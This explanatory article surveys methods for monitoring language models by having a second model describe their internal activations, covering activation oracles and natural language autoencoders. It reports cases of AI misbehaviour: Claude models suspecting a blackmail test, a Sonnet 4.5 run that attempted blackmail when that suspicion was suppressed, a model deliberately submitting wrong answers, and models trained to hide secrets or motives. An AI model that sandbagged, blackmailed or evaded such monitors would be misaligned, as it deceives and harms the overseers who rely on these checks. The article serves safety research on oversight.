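# Monitoring AI Models Through Natural-Language Descriptions of Their Internal and Sensor Signals

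## What does it mean to monitor a model through descriptions of its signals?

Monitoring an AI model through natural-language descriptions means reading sentences about the numbers inside the model, in addition to its text output. A language model converts its input into long lists of numbers before it outputs a word, and people cannot read those lists. A second language model, the verbalizer, can take one of these lists and write a short description of it. An overseer (a person, usually with software to help) then uses the description to judge what the first model, the target model, knows, suspects or intends. Most of the work dates from 2025 and 2026 and deals with language models, though sensor readings raise the same problem.

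The AI company Anthropic has a safety test of whether its model Claude will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 declined, without mentioning in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a test. That possibility did appear in the descriptions of its internal numbers, one of which contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

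If those words accurately describe the model's state, Anthropic can learn little from the refusal about how Claude would treat a real Kyle. But if the verbalizer made them up, an overseer who believes them discards a good result. The overseer cannot tell which is true from the transcript, meaning everything visible in the interaction (prompts, outputs, tool calls and any written reasoning). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the model's true belief.

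### Where the numbers come from

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. An activation is the state of one token's vector at one layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) gives the vector's length in Llama models as 4,096, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens yields about 41 million numbers at a single layer.

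Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at one position on its own. Both add their results to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a normalization step:

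$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream after the previous layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. The activation at layer 20 is therefore the token's original vector plus everything that twenty layers have added to it. After the last layer, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, and those scores determine its prediction.

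That last step discards a lot of information. It reduces thousands of numbers, which by then can reflect all of the preceding text, to one word or part of a word. The vector could encode a suspicion for a long time without affecting which word is most likely next.

Activations are unreadable partly because there are so many of them, and partly because individual units in a network often respond to several unrelated concepts. Trying to look up what a single unit means therefore usually fails. Barez and colleagues instead work with features, which they define as geometric structures in the space of activations (directions, for example) that predict the presence of a concept and causally affect how the model expresses it.

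### From signal to decision

A monitor can miss something because of which activations it reads. The verbalizer in the Kyle case writes around 500 tokens per activation, which makes it impractical to cover a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore took 50 random tokens from each response. Across the blackmail test, this sample revealed awareness of being tested less often than a plain reading of the transcripts did, because Claude's written remarks about testing filled only a small part of a very long response. Sampling doesn't fully explain the difference, because even activations right next to such a remark produced descriptions that left it out. The choice of layer also matters. In a model that researchers had deliberately given a hidden motive, descriptions of a layer just before the midpoint mentioned the motive, but descriptions of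 a layer two-thirds of the way up did not.

The verbalizer then turns the vector into text. It can omit information that was in the vector, and because it is itself a language model, it can also add information that wasn't. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that descriptions often reflected information from the verbalizer more than information from the target model. A verbalizer could also draw inferences from a faint hint in the vector, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have no way to tell which part of an activation led to a given phrase. They also note that some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model may be unable to name a backdoor, a hidden trigger for some trained-in behaviour, even when other techniques can detect it.

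The overseer reads the description but cannot compare it with the original signal. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) bases its analysis on this limitation. In training, a partner network rebuilds the activation from the verbalizer's text, but the human reader never sees the activation and has to decide what is true of it. In practice, software often reads the descriptions first. To count cases of test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model grade each description. The hard part was separating text that refers to a test from text that merely describes an exam-like task. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This is good agreement about what the descriptions mean, but it doesn't show whether they are accurate.

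Finally, someone has to act on the descriptions. The same team marked a transcript as test-aware if any one of its 50 descriptions was, a rule they call arbitrary, and they warn that a measured awareness of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. Evaluators can use the figure to rank evaluations against each other, but to decide on a release they also need to know whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. They can find this out by intervening on the model, but not by reading descriptions alone. According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, Anthropic applied a different readout method to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a blackmail scenario, and found words such as "fake" and "fictional" among its internal patterns before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model attempted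 blackmail in some runs.

### Five things an overseer might read

Descriptions compete with other reading matter, some of it much cheaper.

| What the overseer reads | What produces it | What someone must settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | The target model | Layer and tokens |
| A linear probe's score | A weighted sum of the activation's numbers | One property, with labelled examples of it |
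| A list of active sparse autoencoder (SAE) features | A network that splits the activation into a few entries from a learned list | The size of the list; a person or model adds labels later |
| A description | A verbalizer | Layer and tokens; for some verbalizers, a question |
| Chain of thought | The target model, as part of its output | Nothing about the internals |

The philosopher Chalmers (2025) reviews most of these methods in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* and asks how much each reveals about what a system takes to be true or aims at. Probes work well where the truth is known. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and could read from its activations whether a black tile was on a given square. When they altered the activation to encode a white tile, the network's moves changed accordingly. But training a probe requires correctly labeled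 examples, which are available for a board game but not for a model's intentions. A probe also detects only what its makers thought to look for.

An SAE does not need such a question. The largest one that Anthropic applied to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The features come without labels, and just under half seemed interpretable when Claude was used to interpret them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the slowest stage of the process and the one where it becomes less reliable. Chalmers makes the deeper objection that a list of concepts is not a statement. If the features for *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

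Much of the appeal of descriptions is that sentences can mark that difference. They can also include information nobody asked for. But generating descriptions is a less constrained method than using probes or SAEs, which apply simple operations to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presume that these simpler tools have less capacity than a whole language model to produce content that isn't in the activation.

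A description of a model's signals is easy to confuse with the model's chain of thought, because both consist of sentences. Chain of thought is the reasoning that the target model writes out before its answer, and each step feeds back into the computation of the next. A second process writes the description, and in ordinary monitoring the target model never receives it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) makes a corresponding distinction for the signal itself, separating patterns that operate silently in a model's activations from the text the model writes to itself.

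Chains of thought and descriptions fail differently. A chain of thought can leave out or misstate what drove the answer. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a case from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which a model listed all ten correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted five and changed two of them to wrong ones. A description doesn't depend on the target model's honesty in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that their verbalizer may report honestly even where the target model would not, because its training rewards it for capturing the activation. They offer this only as a possibility, and the verbalizer starts out as a copy of the target model, so it's not clear how much to rely on it.

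### Three kinds of claim

A single description can mix very different kinds of claims. Denamganaï separates truths about the input, truths determined by the activation itself, and truths about the whole computation, including what the model plans or intends. In the Kyle case, "the emails mention an affair" would be about the input, "the activation at this token encodes the idea of a staged scene" would be about the activation, and "Claude declined because it took the scene for a test" would be about the computation.

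A reader can use the transcript to check only a description's claims about the input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, shows a description that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that doesn't contain it, an error that a quick search reveals.

Some claims about what an activation encodes can be checked against an outside label, such as a writer's native language, but no comparable label exists for the claim that a model "suspects a test". *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on English essays by writers with nine different native languages. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model identified the writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. This suggests that the activations carried information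 that direct questioning did not bring out, although the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, may have inferred some of it.

Checking a description against the transcript cannot replace the missing check against the activation, because the two can disagree. An activation need not store every detail of the input, so a claim can be true of the conversation and false of the vector. The reverse can also happen. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that referred to Russian before any plausible cue for it in the prompt. The text did not support these references, but they were apparently right about the model's state, and they led the researchers to faulty training data.

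Denamganaï makes the underlying limit precise. Let $X$ be whatever a monitor reads, let $x$ be what it reads on one occasion, and let $\pi'$ range over possible runs of the model, each with its own set $A^{\text{proc}}(\pi')$ of true claims. The claims that the reading settles are those true in every run that would have looked the same:

$$A_X(x) = \bigcap \{A^{\text{proc}}(\pi') : X(\pi') = x\}$$

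If an overseer already has the transcript, adding the activations can therefore help only with claims that the transcript leaves open, and nobody can check those claims against the transcript. Alignment researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model knows when no one can independently confirm the answer. A single activation is also limited because it is a snapshot. It may contain a plan that the model has already formed, but whether the plan caused the refusal depends on later computation.

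### Logging a system's thoughts

An overseer would ideally have something like the thought log that Chalmers proposes. It would list a system's propositional attitudes over time, meaning its stances (belief, desire, degree of confidence) towards particular propositions. In his small example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, then the move. Further entries could show the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. A thought log of the Kyle run would show whether "this is staged" was a judgement or a passing supposition, how confident the model was, and whether it refused for that reason. Chalmers uses terms like "goal" in a sense minimal enough to apply to a thermostat, so the proposal doesn't require a view on whether AI systems have minds.

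Chalmers acknowledges that a complete log of a system's beliefs may be impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. One remedy is to record only active judgements, which a neural network encodes in its activations. Descriptions of activations would then miss dormant beliefs, which are stored in the weights. There is also no complete theory of what makes an internal state a belief about one thing rather than another. Existing theories define a belief's content by the state's causes or by its effects, and most philosophers doubt that either is enough alone. Chalmers expects the project to take decades. He worries about the privacy of people whose conversations pass through a logged system, and perhaps one day about the privacy of the system itself. He also doesn't think a log would guarantee safety, since a sophisticated AI could find many ways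 to evade it.

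## How can a language model put activations into words?

Nobody has built the log that Chalmers proposes, but language models can already write shorter statements about activations. An early approach, from 2023, used a model to label a network's individual units. In 2024 researchers started putting whole activations into a model's prompt, and by the end of that year they were training models to answer questions about them. The newer methods can describe a single moment in the target model's processing, which a set of labels can't.

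### Labels written in advance

A neuron is a single unit in one of a network's MLP modules, and how strongly it fires varies from token to token. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write labels for the neurons of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* outlines the procedure. GPT-4 receives passages of text with a record of how strongly the neuron fired on them, and writes a short explanation as the label. It then uses the label to predict how strongly the neuron would fire. The label scores higher when the predictions match the actual firing more closely.

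Nobody has to judge the labels by hand, so the team could cover all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, scores rose when the researchers asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and had it revise its label, and more capable models wrote better labels, though people still wrote better ones than GPT-4 did.

A label can get a decent score and still describe the neuron inaccurately. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues treated each label as a strict claim. By this standard, a neuron labelled "years" should fire on every mention of a year and on nothing else, and intervening on it should change how the model handles years. Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts named. Transluce,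 a non-profit research lab, later fine-tuned smaller open models to write and score labels for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers label SAE features in much the same way.

Even with better labels, an overseer would have only a lookup table. The labels are written before anyone has seen a given activation, and software can then only list the labels of whichever units are active. Chalmers's objection to lists of concepts would therefore apply even if the labels were perfect.

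### Inserting an activation into a prompt

Any capable language model can repeat or summarize a passage in its prompt. Early in 2024 two groups tried replacing the passage with an activation. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, first run the target model on its input and save one activation, $h_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$, from layer $\ell^*$ and token $i^*$. They then run the same model again on a new prompt such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message", where [X] is a meaningless placeholder. At an early layer $k$ of this second run, they overwrite the placeholder's vector, at position $s$, with the saved activation:

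$$\bar h_s^{k} = h_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$$

The remaining layers process that vector as if it had come from a message. The model continues the prompt token by token, and the continuation is the description. With Llama 2 70B, the researchers used five copies of the placeholder, inserted the activation at layer 3, and started the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".

Chen and colleagues hypothesize that a vector from late in one run can still be meaningful near the start of another because every layer adds its output to the same stream, which would push the layers towards a common format. They tested the idea on text-game worlds, where the game software records the true state of every object. Given an activation, the model had to choose between two states of an object, such as open and closed. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and did about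 as well as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

The model also tends to keep writing after it has run out of signal. An activation might yield "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" when it encodes only "Mount Everest" and the rest follows from ordinary word association. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word $t_i$ by how much the inserted activation $h$ raised its probability, given the prompt $I$ and the words already written:

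$$\text{score}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

A word scores near zero if it would have come next anyway. This scoring method is sensible and takes little compute, but it only measures whether the activation influenced the word, and an activation could also make a false word more likely.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this kind of insertion. The user chooses the prompt, the position and layer at which to insert the activation, the model that reads it, and a function that may transform the activation first. Many older readout methods are special cases of this framework.

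Their best-known example follows the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" through the first layers of Vicuna 13B. The prompt contains a few entries of the form "name: description" and ends with a placeholder name, so that the model describes whatever replaces it. When the researchers inserted the phrase's final-token activation from layer 1 or 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. From layer 4 it described a title for female sovereigns or queens consort, from layer 5 the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales, and from layer 6 Diana herself, with her dates. The final token starts out representing little more than "Wales", and the early layers gradually bring in the words before it, which a list of labels prepared in advance would not have shown.

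Patchscopes also did well against linear probes. On twelve tasks, such as naming a company's chief executive from the activation at the company's name, it did significantly better on six and clearly worse on only one. It found 48% of the chief executives, and the probe found 5%. Two features of the set-up favoured Patchscopes. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very little for training a probe. The researchers also inserted each activation at every layer and counted the answer as correct if it appeared in any of the outputs. This scoring rule makes a large difference. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested Llama 3.1 8B on six similar categories, where it scored between 21% and 73% when an answer from any insertion layer counted, but between 4% and 22% with one fixed layer for reading and one for insertion. An overseer who doesn't already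 know the answer can't tell which layer's output is correct.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that moving the activation into a new prompt guarantees that nothing else from the original input can leak into the description. But they caution that the layers after the insertion process the activation further, so a correct answer shows only that the reading model could derive it from the activation, not that the activation already contained it.

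A more basic reason for the unreliability is that an ordinary model receives only word vectors at its input positions, and nobody has trained it to interpret a vector from the middle of another run. Barez and colleagues describe the inserted activation as out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training. The obvious remedy is to train the model on such inputs.

### Training a model to answer questions

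To train a model to answer questions about activations, researchers need activations for which they already know some correct answers. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, create these by controlling the input. They have a language model write instructions for an assistant, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about those instructions. The target model then processes a conversation that contains the instructions, and the researchers save its activations. Each training item consists of the activations, a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and the known answer. The verbalizer, a fine-tuned language model, learns to answer the question from the activations, without receiving the conversation. Pan and colleagues compare this to teaching models to discuss images, with the activations in place of the image.

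An overseer can ask a trained verbalizer an ordinary question, whereas a Patchscope needs a new prompt for each kind of information and can fail after small changes to the wording. But a trained verbalizer may work only for questions like those in its training data, which Barez and colleagues list as one of the method's main weaknesses. The first trained verbalizers were all narrow. One described SAE features, another answered questions about an assistant's instructions, and one that Transluce built described what a model had inferred about its user.

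### The activation oracle

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to build a general version. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model. The researchers add a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and for the open models they train only those weights. With the adapter switched off, the oracle is the target model again, so the researchers need only one copy in memory to produce the activations and then train the oracle to interpret them.

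The prompt to the oracle gives the number of the layer, one placeholder for each activation, and a question. For three activations from a film review it could be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each question mark is a placeholder. After the oracle's second layer, the software changes the vector $h_i$ at each placeholder by adding the corresponding activation $v_i$:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

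The double bars denote a vector's length. Dividing $v_i$ by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by $\lVert h_i \rVert$ then makes it as long as the placeholder's vector. If the placeholder's vector has length 10 and the activation has length 300, the oracle shrinks the activation to length 10 before adding it. The same oracle can therefore read activations from different layers, which may differ greatly in length, and even the difference between two activations, but it loses any information that the original length carried.

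Karvonen and colleagues first replaced the placeholder's vector with the activation, as Pan and colleagues had done. During training, the vectors that reached the placeholder positions grew to 100,000 times their normal length at the second layer. Karvonen and colleagues then switched to adding the activation at a matched length, which fixed the problem.

About one million training examples go into an oracle, of three kinds:

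| Training data | Examples | What the oracle has to do | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions, from LatentQA | 64,000 | Answer questions about an assistant's instructions | The instructions |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no, e.g. "Is this statement true?" | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write out the tokens just before or after the activations | The text itself |

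Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can generate as much data for it as they like from any text. Half of the data came from web pages and half from chat logs. The activations and the tokens to predict never overlap, so the oracle has to use the information an activation contains about the surrounding text. Each stretch of text is short, up to 20 tokens in the paper's main text and up to 50 in its appendix.

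Two-thirds of the classification examples supply only a single activation, because an oracle given a whole sequence could solve many of these tasks by text inversion (reconstructing the original sentence and answering from that). The researchers also vary which token the activation comes from, because oracles that always received an activation from the same position generalized badly.

Training an oracle took about 10 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, and 90 hours of processor time on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. A university group could afford this, but each oracle works only on the model it was built for and fine-tuned versions of that model.

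The variety of the training data seems to matter as well as the amount. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen oracles on 400,000 examples each. The first was trained only on system-prompt questions and classification, while 60% of the second's examples were context prediction. The second did better on most tests despite having far fewer question-answering examples, and an oracle trained on the full million examples did better still.

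### From a prompt to an answer

One test uses the party game Taboo. In an earlier study, Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 9B to hint at a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracle on these models. Suppose the word is "tree".

1. The researchers send the Taboo model the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The model gives a harmless reply that doesn't contain the word.
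2. They save the activation, from halfway up the layers, at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. At that point the model has processed the demand and hasn't yet written anything.
3. They give the oracle the layer number, one question mark and the question "What is the secret word in this text?" After the second layer, the software adds the rescaled activation to the vector at the question mark.
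4. The oracle generates text as usual, and answers "tree".

The word appears in neither prompt. It is stored only in the fine-tuned model's weights, through which it influences the activation. The oracle was not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, so its success suggests that fine-tuning leaves the model's internal format mostly unchanged. Across the whole Taboo test, the oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals. It usually gives an answer even when it can't determine the right one.

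An oracle's answer also comes with no explanation of how the oracle produced it. A researcher can inspect a linear probe's weights or switch off SAE features one at a time, but can check an oracle's answer only by already knowing the correct answer or finding it another way.

### What the 2026 recipe changed

Users found these oracles hard to work with, and the answers were often too vague to disprove. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) traces part of the problem to the LatentQA questions. Many of them ask for details of a complicated prompt when the given activation may not contain those details. An oracle trained on such questions learns to guess or to give answers too general to be wrong.

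Their replacement starts from the target model's own chain of thought. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The oracle receives those activations and has to answer the question. In effect, it learns to report where the reasoning is heading, which is much closer to what an overseer wants to know than whether the model is talking like a pirate.

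The team also built AObench, a set of eleven tests scored so that guessing gives roughly zero. On Qwen3-8B, the original recipe scored 0.244. The new questions alone raised that to 0.310, the largest single gain. Replacing web text with the target model's own reasoning in the context-prediction task alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.274. (Bauer and colleagues describe the original as trained only on pretraining text, but Karvonen's appendix shows that half of it was chat data and none of it was the target model's own output.) Reading layer 22 instead of layer 18 added 0.025, and reading five neighbouring layers together added about 0.05. Doubling the strength of the injected activation gave a small further gain. The team suspects this helps because language models tend to spread their attention over many tokens, so a single decisive token has to stand out.

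With all four changes the score reached 0.435, but Bauer and colleagues call the improvement in capability marginal. They consider the gain in usability substantial, because the new oracle follows instructions better and gives more specific answers. Its specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. There is some reason to be cautious about all these figures, since the same team designed the training and the benchmark, and it warns that the language models grading open-ended answers are noisy.

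The team also found that oracles do much better when they read more activations. On a task about whether a model was going to revise its reasoning, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it read only the last token, and 2.10 when it read the last 50. When the team trained an oracle for one specific task, it could match a linear probe but never significantly beat it. So a probe is the better choice for a property that an overseer can name in advance and has examples of, while an oracle makes more sense for open questions, such as why a model changed course.

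### Can one model read another's activations?

So far, nearly every verbalizer has been a copy of the model it reads or a close relative. Different models learn different internal formats, so there is no reason to expect a direction that encodes "France" in one to mean anything in another. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had some success using one model to read another in the same family. Vicuna 13B generally described entities from Vicuna 7B's activations better than Vicuna 7B did. A verbalizer that worked outside its own family would be valuable because one strong verbalizer could then serve many models, and overseers wouldn't have to rely on a copy of the model they suspect.

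*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests this directly. The researchers took activations from Llama 3.1 8B and had either Llama or Mistral's Ministral 8B answer factual questions about them. For the LatentQA method, they trained both models on Llama's activations. For Patchscopes, they learned a mapping from Llama's activation format to Ministral's. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

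| Question | LatentQA, read by Llama | LatentQA, read by Ministral | Patchscopes, read by Llama | Patchscopes, read by Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| The country a food comes from | 45 | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| An athlete's position | 66 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| An athlete's sport | 84 | 20 | 22 | 14 |
| The company behind a product | 67 | 5 | 14 | 14 |
| A star's constellation | 41 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

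With LatentQA, accuracy drops sharply in every row. Patchscopes accuracy can't fall nearly as far, because at this single pair of layers it is already very low even when Llama reads its own activations. In the same study, Ministral answered most of these questions well from plain text, so missing knowledge doesn't explain its failure to extract the answers from Llama's activations.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) addresses the mismatch with an adapter, a small trained network that sits between the two models and turns each activation into a series of vectors in the reader's input format. The researchers first freeze the reader and train only the adapter, on reconstructing the text that led up to the activation. Then they train the adapter together with a LoRA on the reader, using about 950,000 questions and answers.

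With this method, Qwen3-4B could read Llama 3.1 8B's activations about as well as Llama could. The researchers compared answers with reference answers using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. Llama reading itself scored 0.379 and Qwen reading Llama scored 0.369, while differences of about 0.01 mean very little here. On the same questions, an activation oracle for Llama scored 0.362 and Patchscopes scored −0.147. Moving to another model can take even less training. When the researchers kept a reader they had already trained and fitted only a new adapter for Llama, the score dropped to 0.346.

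This is consistent with the table, because the questions for the Universal Activation Verbalizer are about things in the input text, such as a person's profession or the gist of a passage, and the first training stage is explicitly text inversion. Llama's knowledge of a currency that the text never mentions is harder to extract and closer to what an auditor needs. The inputs were also at most 64 tokens long, and every layer of every model needs its own adapter.

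The same work includes a control experiment in which the trained reader received no activations. It still did much better than an untrained model on classification questions, apparently because it had learned what the answers usually look like, but its performance fell sharply on questions about specific facts. Good results on yes/no questions are therefore weak evidence that a verbalizer is reading the activations.

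### Readouts with less freedom

Some designs limit what the verbalizer can write. The simplest readouts only rank single tokens from the model's vocabulary, which leaves little room for fabricated content but splits up concepts that span several tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give Llama 3.1 8B a sentence that describes a black hole without naming it and asks for its boundary. The model should represent "black hole" before it answers "event horizon", but a single-token readout shows only "black", ranked eighth.

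Gong and colleagues' method, Concept Lens, proposes phrases and then checks them in a separate step. A language model extends the top-ranked tokens from a single-token readout into candidate phrases, using the original prompt as a guide. The software then places each phrase in a fixed, unrelated prompt, derives a vector from the resulting activations, and ranks the phrases only by how closely their vectors match the activation under study. Across five models, the right concept ranked in the top ten in 37% or 55% of cases, depending on which readout supplied the tokens, compared with 22% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten at least 80% of the time, so most failures occurred because the language model never proposed it.

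In one of their examples, a model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two similar puzzles, one of which contradicted itself. The model's answer didn't mention the problem, but the readout for the faulty puzzle included "contradiction between the statements". Because each phrase comes with its own vector, the researchers can also swap one concept for another inside the model. When they did, the answer tended to change accordingly.

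Transluce's Predictive Concept Decoders, which Bauer and colleagues place in the same line of work as activation oracles, use two networks. One compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and the other gives free-form answers to questions from that list rather than directly from the activations. The overseer can read the list alongside the answer, though the answering network may still fill gaps from its own knowledge.

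## How can descriptions be trained when nobody knows the right answer?

Researchers can train an activation oracle because they already know the answers to its training questions. But they don't know what the target model is representing in an activation from an ordinary conversation. It may be a suspicion, a half-formed plan or nothing of interest, so nobody can write the correct description for a verbalizer to imitate.

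Translation suggests a way around this. Someone who has a sentence translated into a language they can't read, and then back again, can still compare the result with the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply the same idea to activations, and so, independently, does Chalnev in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. A verbalizer turns an activation into text, a second network turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards text that makes the two activations match. The original activation serves as the answer key, so nobody has to know what it means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the pair of networks a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. (An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then restore it.)

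### From activation to text and back

In Anthropic's account, an NLA starts from three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and only supplies activations. The verbalizer learns to turn an activation into text, and the reconstructor learns to turn that text back into an activation.

The verbalizer always receives the same prompt, an instruction to write four or five snippets of text describing a vector. The software rescales the activation $h$ to a fixed length, far longer than an ordinary token's input vector, and inserts it at a placeholder in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues haven't studied why this works, but they suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged and reaches the later layers, which can interpret it. The verbalizer then writes a description, $z$, one token at a time.

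The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ inside another fixed prompt that presents it as a text to summarize, and the software takes the activation at the prompt's last token. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes, this activation is the state of a model that has just read a description, so it still has to be converted into an estimate of $h$. A learned affine map does this by multiplying the activation by a matrix and adding a constant vector, which gives the estimate $\hat h$. The reconstructor never receives $h$ or the text that the target model was reading, so its only information about $h$ comes from the description.

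The loss is the squared distance between the two vectors, averaged over many activations and descriptions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2\right]$$

A raw distance means little without knowing how much activations vary to begin with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar h$:

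$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2\right]}$$

Suppose that activations lie at an average squared distance of 1.0 from their mean, and that the reconstructions are off by an average squared distance of 0.3. The FVE is then 1 − 0.3/1.0 = 0.7. Always guessing the mean would give 0, and a perfect reconstruction would give 1. Because the distances are squared, an FVE of 0.7 makes the reconstructions seem closer than they are. The typical error is the square root of 0.3, or about 0.55, which is more than half the typical error from guessing the mean. The FVE also measures geometric variation, not how many facts were recovered, so the missing 30% could be unimportant or could include what an overseer needed to know.

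### One training step

Each round of training has three parts:

1. The software draws a batch of activations that the target model produced while reading ordinary text. The verbalizer writes several different descriptions of each one.
2. The reconstructor estimates the activation from each description, and the software adjusts the reconstructor's weights slightly to reduce the squared distance. This is ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets.
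3. The software scores each description by how well the reconstructor did with it, and adjusts the verbalizer to make high-scoring descriptions more likely.

The two networks need different kinds of training because the reconstructor outputs numbers, while the verbalizer outputs words. For numbers, calculus gives the direction in which to change each weight. A word is a discrete choice that the verbalizer samples, so the error can't flow back through it in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a high reward. The basic reward here is the loss with its sign reversed:

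$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$$

Training for the open models uses an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several descriptions of the same activation. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the average reward is −0.35. The first two score above average, so training makes them more likely and the other two less likely. Some activations are harder to describe than others, and this comparison avoids having to decide what a good score would be for each one.

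A training run involves a great deal of trial and error. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a run for Qwen3-8B that used 256 activations per round and eight descriptions of each activation over 500 rounds, or about a million descriptions in total.

In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward the negative logarithm of the error. They added the logarithm because Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, occasionally produces activations of enormous length, and the errors on those outweighed the rest. They now rescale every activation to length 1 before measuring errors, so the logarithm is no longer needed for that purpose. Informal tests suggest that removing it would slow training but produce substantially better writing at the same FVE.

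### Keeping the text readable

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be in English. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, and nonsense text that the reconstructor can decode would score as well as a clear sentence. In early experiments without preliminary training, some runs did degenerate into garbled text even as the FVE rose.

A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the target model, with no training in reading activations, first produces nonsense. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs the verbalizer already produces, so if all of them are nonsense, it will presumably reinforce whichever nonsense happens to help the reconstructor.

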